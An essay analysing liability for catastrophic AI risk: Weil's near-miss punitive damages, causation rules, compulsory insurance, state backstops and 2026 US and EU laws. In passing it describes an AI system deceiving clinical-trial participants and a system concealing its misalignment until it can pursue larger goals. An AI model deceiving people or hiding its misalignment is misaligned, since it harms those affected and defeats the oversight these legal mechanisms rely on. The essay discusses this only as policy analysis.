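The charge can be enormous even when the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Weil would charge a developer that created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction a millionth of the loss. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the developer would owe $80 billion, without counting future generations.

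### How large the award must be

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. The release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of harm, and it creates no other risk. For the developer's expected punitive damages to equal N, the punitive award in that near miss must be $1 billion / 0.01, or $100 billion, which is a thousand times the compensatory damages.

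Weil's formula gives this result if CT is the expected compensable harm, which is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. But Weil's post also describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $100 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $10 million, or 1% of the harm it risked. Likewise, if the accident in the clinical trial example had only a 1% chance of happening, the $2 billion award would cost the developer $20 million in expectation. A statute should therefore define CT as the compensable harm expected at the time of release.

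A developer with assets w can pay such an award in full only if the near miss has a probability of at least N/w. With $130 billion, roughly Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026, that minimum is 0.8%, so the 1% near miss in the example is just likely enough. With $10 billion, the minimum is 10%. The smaller developer would lose everything in the 1% near miss, so it would expect to pay $100 million, a tenth of what it should. That is still a hundred times the $1 million it would expect to pay if courts acted only after the catastrophe.

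The US Constitution may be a tighter limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine times compensatory damages, the punitive award in the example could be at most $900 million, and the developer's expected payment would be $9 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. In a lawsuit over a near miss, those people include almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

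Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. The most useful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far larger loss. The punitive award was about 526 times the compensation, which is still well below a thousand. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, as Weil proposes, but they cannot override a constitutional limit.

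### Near misses of uncertain origin

In the clinical trial, nobody doubts that the AI system deceived the participants. Weil's posts do not discuss near misses in which causation is uncertain. In those cases, whether the proposal works depends on the choice between the threshold rule and proportional liability. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic and is not Weil's.

Suppose the $100 million accident could also happen without the model, and nobody can tell which accidents the model caused. The model still adds a 1% chance of the accident. Under proportional liability, the court multiplies both the compensatory and the punitive damages by c. The table shows only the punitive damages.

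| Background risk of the accident | c | Threshold rule: award | Threshold rule: developer expects to pay | Proportional liability: award | Proportional liability: developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.5% | 67% | $100 billion | $1.5 billion | $67 billion | $1 billion |
| 1.5% | 40% | 0 | 0 | $40 billion | $1 billion |

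When c is 40%, the threshold rule blocks the whole award, so the developer pays nothing for either the near miss or the catastrophe. Proportional liability keeps the developer's expected payment at $1 billion by making it pay smaller awards more often. Smaller awards are also easier to collect, since a developer with $50 billion could pay $40 billion but not $100 billion. Proportional liability does not help with the constitutional limit on punitive damages, because compensatory damages shrink by the same fraction and the ratio between the two remains a thousand to one.

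The problem will mostly affect misuse, such as when someone tries to start an epidemic but makes only a few dozen people ill. The developer can argue that the attacker did not need its model, and the trial evidence on biological uplift is consistent with a c well below 50%. Such misuse is also one of the main catastrophic risks that the punitive damages should cover.

The court has to use the same comparison for N as for c, so under negligence N should include only the catastrophic risk that due care would have removed. If due care would have reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, N would be $500 million instead of $1 billion.

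### Catastrophes without a warning

The proposal fails if a compensable near miss is unlikely to come before a catastrophe, as Weil accepts in both the *Centerpiece* article and a separate post. Developers and their insurers have little reason to worry about the award if they are confident that no near miss will happen. However, Weil doesn't see strong grounds for thinking that near misses will be rare.

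Weil says, though, that the harm in the clinical trial example could have been much greater if the system had concealed its misalignment until it could pursue more ambitious goals. A system capable of that would behave well until the catastrophe, so this more dangerous kind of deception would produce fewer near misses. An epidemic might also come without warning, since an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt leaves no smaller case for a court to hear.

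Developers might also prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil's formula partly deals with this. If the developer halves the chance of the near miss to 0.5% but leaves N at $1 billion, the award doubles to $200 billion and the expected payment stays the same. But the developer with $130 billion cannot pay that much, so it would expect to pay 0.5% of $130 billion, or $650 million. It would save $350 million without making the catastrophe any less likely. If it eliminated near misses completely, as Weil acknowledges, it would pay no punitive damages.

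The elasticities don't solve this problem, because they only divide the punitive damages among the accidents that do happen. A solution would have to come from outside the lawsuit, such as a duty to report incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### Whether courts would be guessing

The most detailed criticism comes from Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes state insurance instead. Trout argues that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and vary widely. In his view, developers would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, so they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. He also objects that the change would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would affect all of tort law.

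Variation in juries' estimates can reduce what a developer pays on average, because its assets limit what it pays when an award is too high, but not when an award is too low. Suppose one jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, when the right figure is 1 in 10,000. The awards would be $1 trillion and $10 billion. A developer with $130 billion in assets would pay all of it in the first case and $10 billion in the second, an average of $70 billion instead of $100 billion. If causation is also in doubt, the court multiplies the estimated chance of catastrophe by a second uncertain estimate, the probability that the developer caused the harm.

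Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk, because nobody can otherwise judge whether a precaution is worthwhile. Juries would estimate it after a system had failed, with help from expert witnesses and new information about how the system fails. This is a good answer to the view that regulation avoids the problem. However, Weil's rule for N weakens the point about new information, because evaluators must estimate the risk as it looked before the accident. They can use the failure to decide what to examine, but not to revise the probability they would have given at the time.

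### Other ways to charge for the risk

Each alternative can be judged by whether it makes a developer pay for the expected harm without anyone having to prove causation. The table uses the developer with $130 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1% chance of a $100 million near miss. It leaves out ordinary compensation for the near miss. In the right-hand column, c is 40% for both the near miss and the catastrophe.

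| Method | Expected payment if causation is certain | Expected payment if c is 40% and the threshold rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Damages after the catastrophe | $13 million | 0 |
| Punitive damages for the near miss | $1 billion | 0 |
| The same, limited to nine times compensation | $9 million | 0 |
| Premium for $200 billion of compulsory liability insurance | $20 million | 0 |
| Charge for the risk itself | $1 billion | $1 billion |

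**Damages after the catastrophe.** The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a second model bill from the organization, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for an event, or a series of events within 12 months, that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but a developer would be liable only for harm "caused by its model". The $100 million near miss would usually be too small to qualify, so the bill would help victims after a disaster but add little to the $13 million.

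An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. The proposal is based on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. If the companies together had $1 trillion, the expected payment would rise to $100 million, and each company would have a reason to monitor the others. Victims would still have to prove which AI model caused the catastrophe.

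Under liability for the risk itself, a court or the state could charge the developer $1 billion when it releases the model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Nobody would have to prove what caused an injury, only how much risk the developer added. But people could not collect the money through ordinary lawsuits, because each of 8 billion people would be owed only about 13 cents. In practice, a government would have to collect it as a tax or fee. If a catastrophe then happened, a court would have to deduct the charge from the damages to avoid making the developer pay twice.

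Weil thinks a tax suits climate change better than AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does a fairly predictable amount of harm, but tracing a flood to a particular emission is nearly impossible. With AI, the harm should be easier to trace, but the risk that a particular decision adds is harder to measure. This is right about most ordinary harms. For catastrophes, though, Weil's punitive damages require measuring that added risk, just as the tax does. A court has to measure it only for the few models that cause a near miss, but the developers of other models pay nothing.

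### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself, but doubts that a cap much greater than about $200 billion would make developers more careful and thinks it might only make them less active.

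With insurance, the insurer judges the risk instead of the developer. A developer that underestimates the danger is more likely to proceed than one that estimates it correctly, a problem known as the winner's curse. The insurer's premium turns an uncertain future cost into a certain present one, and the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk.

Insurers may also act like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers nuclear plants' liability to third parties, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the owners. Operators who belong to the industry's own mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs separate inspections. Trout reports that the institute once told a utility's board and the regulator that the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored warnings, and that both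 were fired as a result.

But an insurer charges for the damages it expects to pay, which can be far less than the expected harm. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion payout, the premium is about $20 million before expenses and profit, compared with $1 billion of expected harm. If claims will fail under the threshold rule because c is 40%, the insurer has no reason to charge for them. Compulsory insurance therefore solves part of the insolvency problem but doesn't solve the causation problem, and it works better with proportional liability than with the threshold rule.

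A legislature could combine mandatory insurance with the punitive damages Weil proposes, and Weil favors insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The premium might then approach $1 billion. States such as California and New York, which do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, would have to change their laws.

Insurers may also refuse to cover catastrophic risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six conditions for an insurable risk, adapted from a 1982 list by the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner. Four of these are that the loss is random, that its size is limited, that there is enough information to assess it, and that both sides can accept the premium. A catastrophe that could cost $10 trillion and has never happened fails at least the conditions on size and information. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers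 might be unable to cover such risks, and that the evidence on how well insurers control their customers' behavior is disputed.

The United States dealt with this problem for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the Act's three layers of coverage: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The paper recommends something similar for AI and adds that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, to be introduced in stages.

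Weil opposes this model because it frees developers from the largest losses. Weil thinks that was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. In the example, private layers as large as those for nuclear power would cover $13.5 billion of a $10 trillion loss, or 0.14%. The act is a good model for compensating victims of moderately large disasters, but it would do little to deter very large ones unless the government charged for the layer it covers.

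### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run of a model above a certain level of computing power. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, and in return the government would cover the catastrophic losses. The fee can work even for extinction, because developers pay it before anything happens. It also doesn't require anyone to show that a particular model caused a particular loss.

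The hard part is estimating the risk without relying on what developers choose to reveal. Trout proposes regular surveys of independent experts, government staff, insurers and the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say, and they earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

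Honest experts can still be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of past catastrophes. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The fee might also fail to reward safety. Trout criticizes nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. But Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. If it depended on nothing else, a developer that halved its chance of catastrophe would pay the same fee, even though it had prevented $500 million of expected harm. The survey would have to cover individual developers' safeguards to correct this.

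Trout would spend the revenue on safety research. Because this research helps every developer, each would prefer that others fund it. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that state-backed schemes generally leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. This applies strongly to a free guarantee, but much less when a developer pays $1 billion for $1 billion of expected harm. Any underestimate of the risk would still subsidize the developer.

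### Liability or regulation at the center

Regulation requires the developer to take precautions instead of charging it for expected harm. A regulator can enforce these requirements without proving that anyone has been hurt. Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about whether regulation or charging for expected harm should be the main tool.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation exists and a useful supplement afterwards. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair, and courts develop new rules slowly because most cases settle. Tort law can also discourage useful models whose benefits go mainly to people other than the developer. But courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence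 many courts than one agency.

Weil argues for making liability the centerpiece because developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. Making developers pay for that risk deals with the problem directly and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that know most about them. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that liability adjusts automatically as the risk changes. A regulator can require known precautions, but developers would probably adopt those anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. Only strict liability gives them a reason to look for precautions nobody has invented yet. Because courts are slow, Weil would have legislatures announce the rules before the first case. Where AI benefits people who don't pay for it, Weil prefers subsidies to excusing developers from liability.

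Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that governments building their own AI would hardly respond to the threat of damages. Weil also concedes that some causal links are too indirect for any court to impose liability. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI rushed out a dangerous system in response, nobody could hold Meta liable for the result.

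Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the article that Weil criticizes, has since become more doubtful about tort law. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI for the time being, because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought these capabilities were emerging and regulation in advance was urgent. One reason is that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, even though better information about those risks may be what society needs most.

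A large pending judgment can also make a developer more reckless. Suppose a developer with $20 billion expects to lose a $100 billion case over a near miss. If it releases another dangerous model before the judgment, it might earn enough to survive. If that model causes a disaster, the developer is no worse off, because the first judgment would have bankrupted it anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. The punitive damages that Weil proposes would create this situation more often than ordinary damages do, because they are designed to be very large.

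As Weil points out, regulators also have to estimate the risk, and they must do it earlier than a jury. But a regulator can order tests that would improve the estimate, while a court usually has to work with whatever tests the developer chose to run. Regulation also has a clear advantage for catastrophes that come without warnings, where Weil acknowledges that near-miss damages do not work. Liability has the advantage where accidents are frequent, courts can estimate causation, and nobody yet knows the best precaution.

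### What the law requires in December 2026

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, mainly through disclosure requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November. Both laws cover misuse of models as well as models that act on their own. According to Ramakrishnan, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

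Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

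None of these laws charges a developer for the risk that remains after it complies. The developer in the example could publish its framework, report every incident and pass its audits, and still pay nothing for $1 billion of expected harm. But the reporting duties could help a court use Weil's formula, because incident reports are evidence of how often near misses happen.

As introduced in February 2026, a different Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would make compliance a defense. A frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe nothing for a catastrophe, even if c were 100%. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protections give companies less reason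 to do more than the regulations require, and could keep safety practices from improving while people still know little about AI safety.
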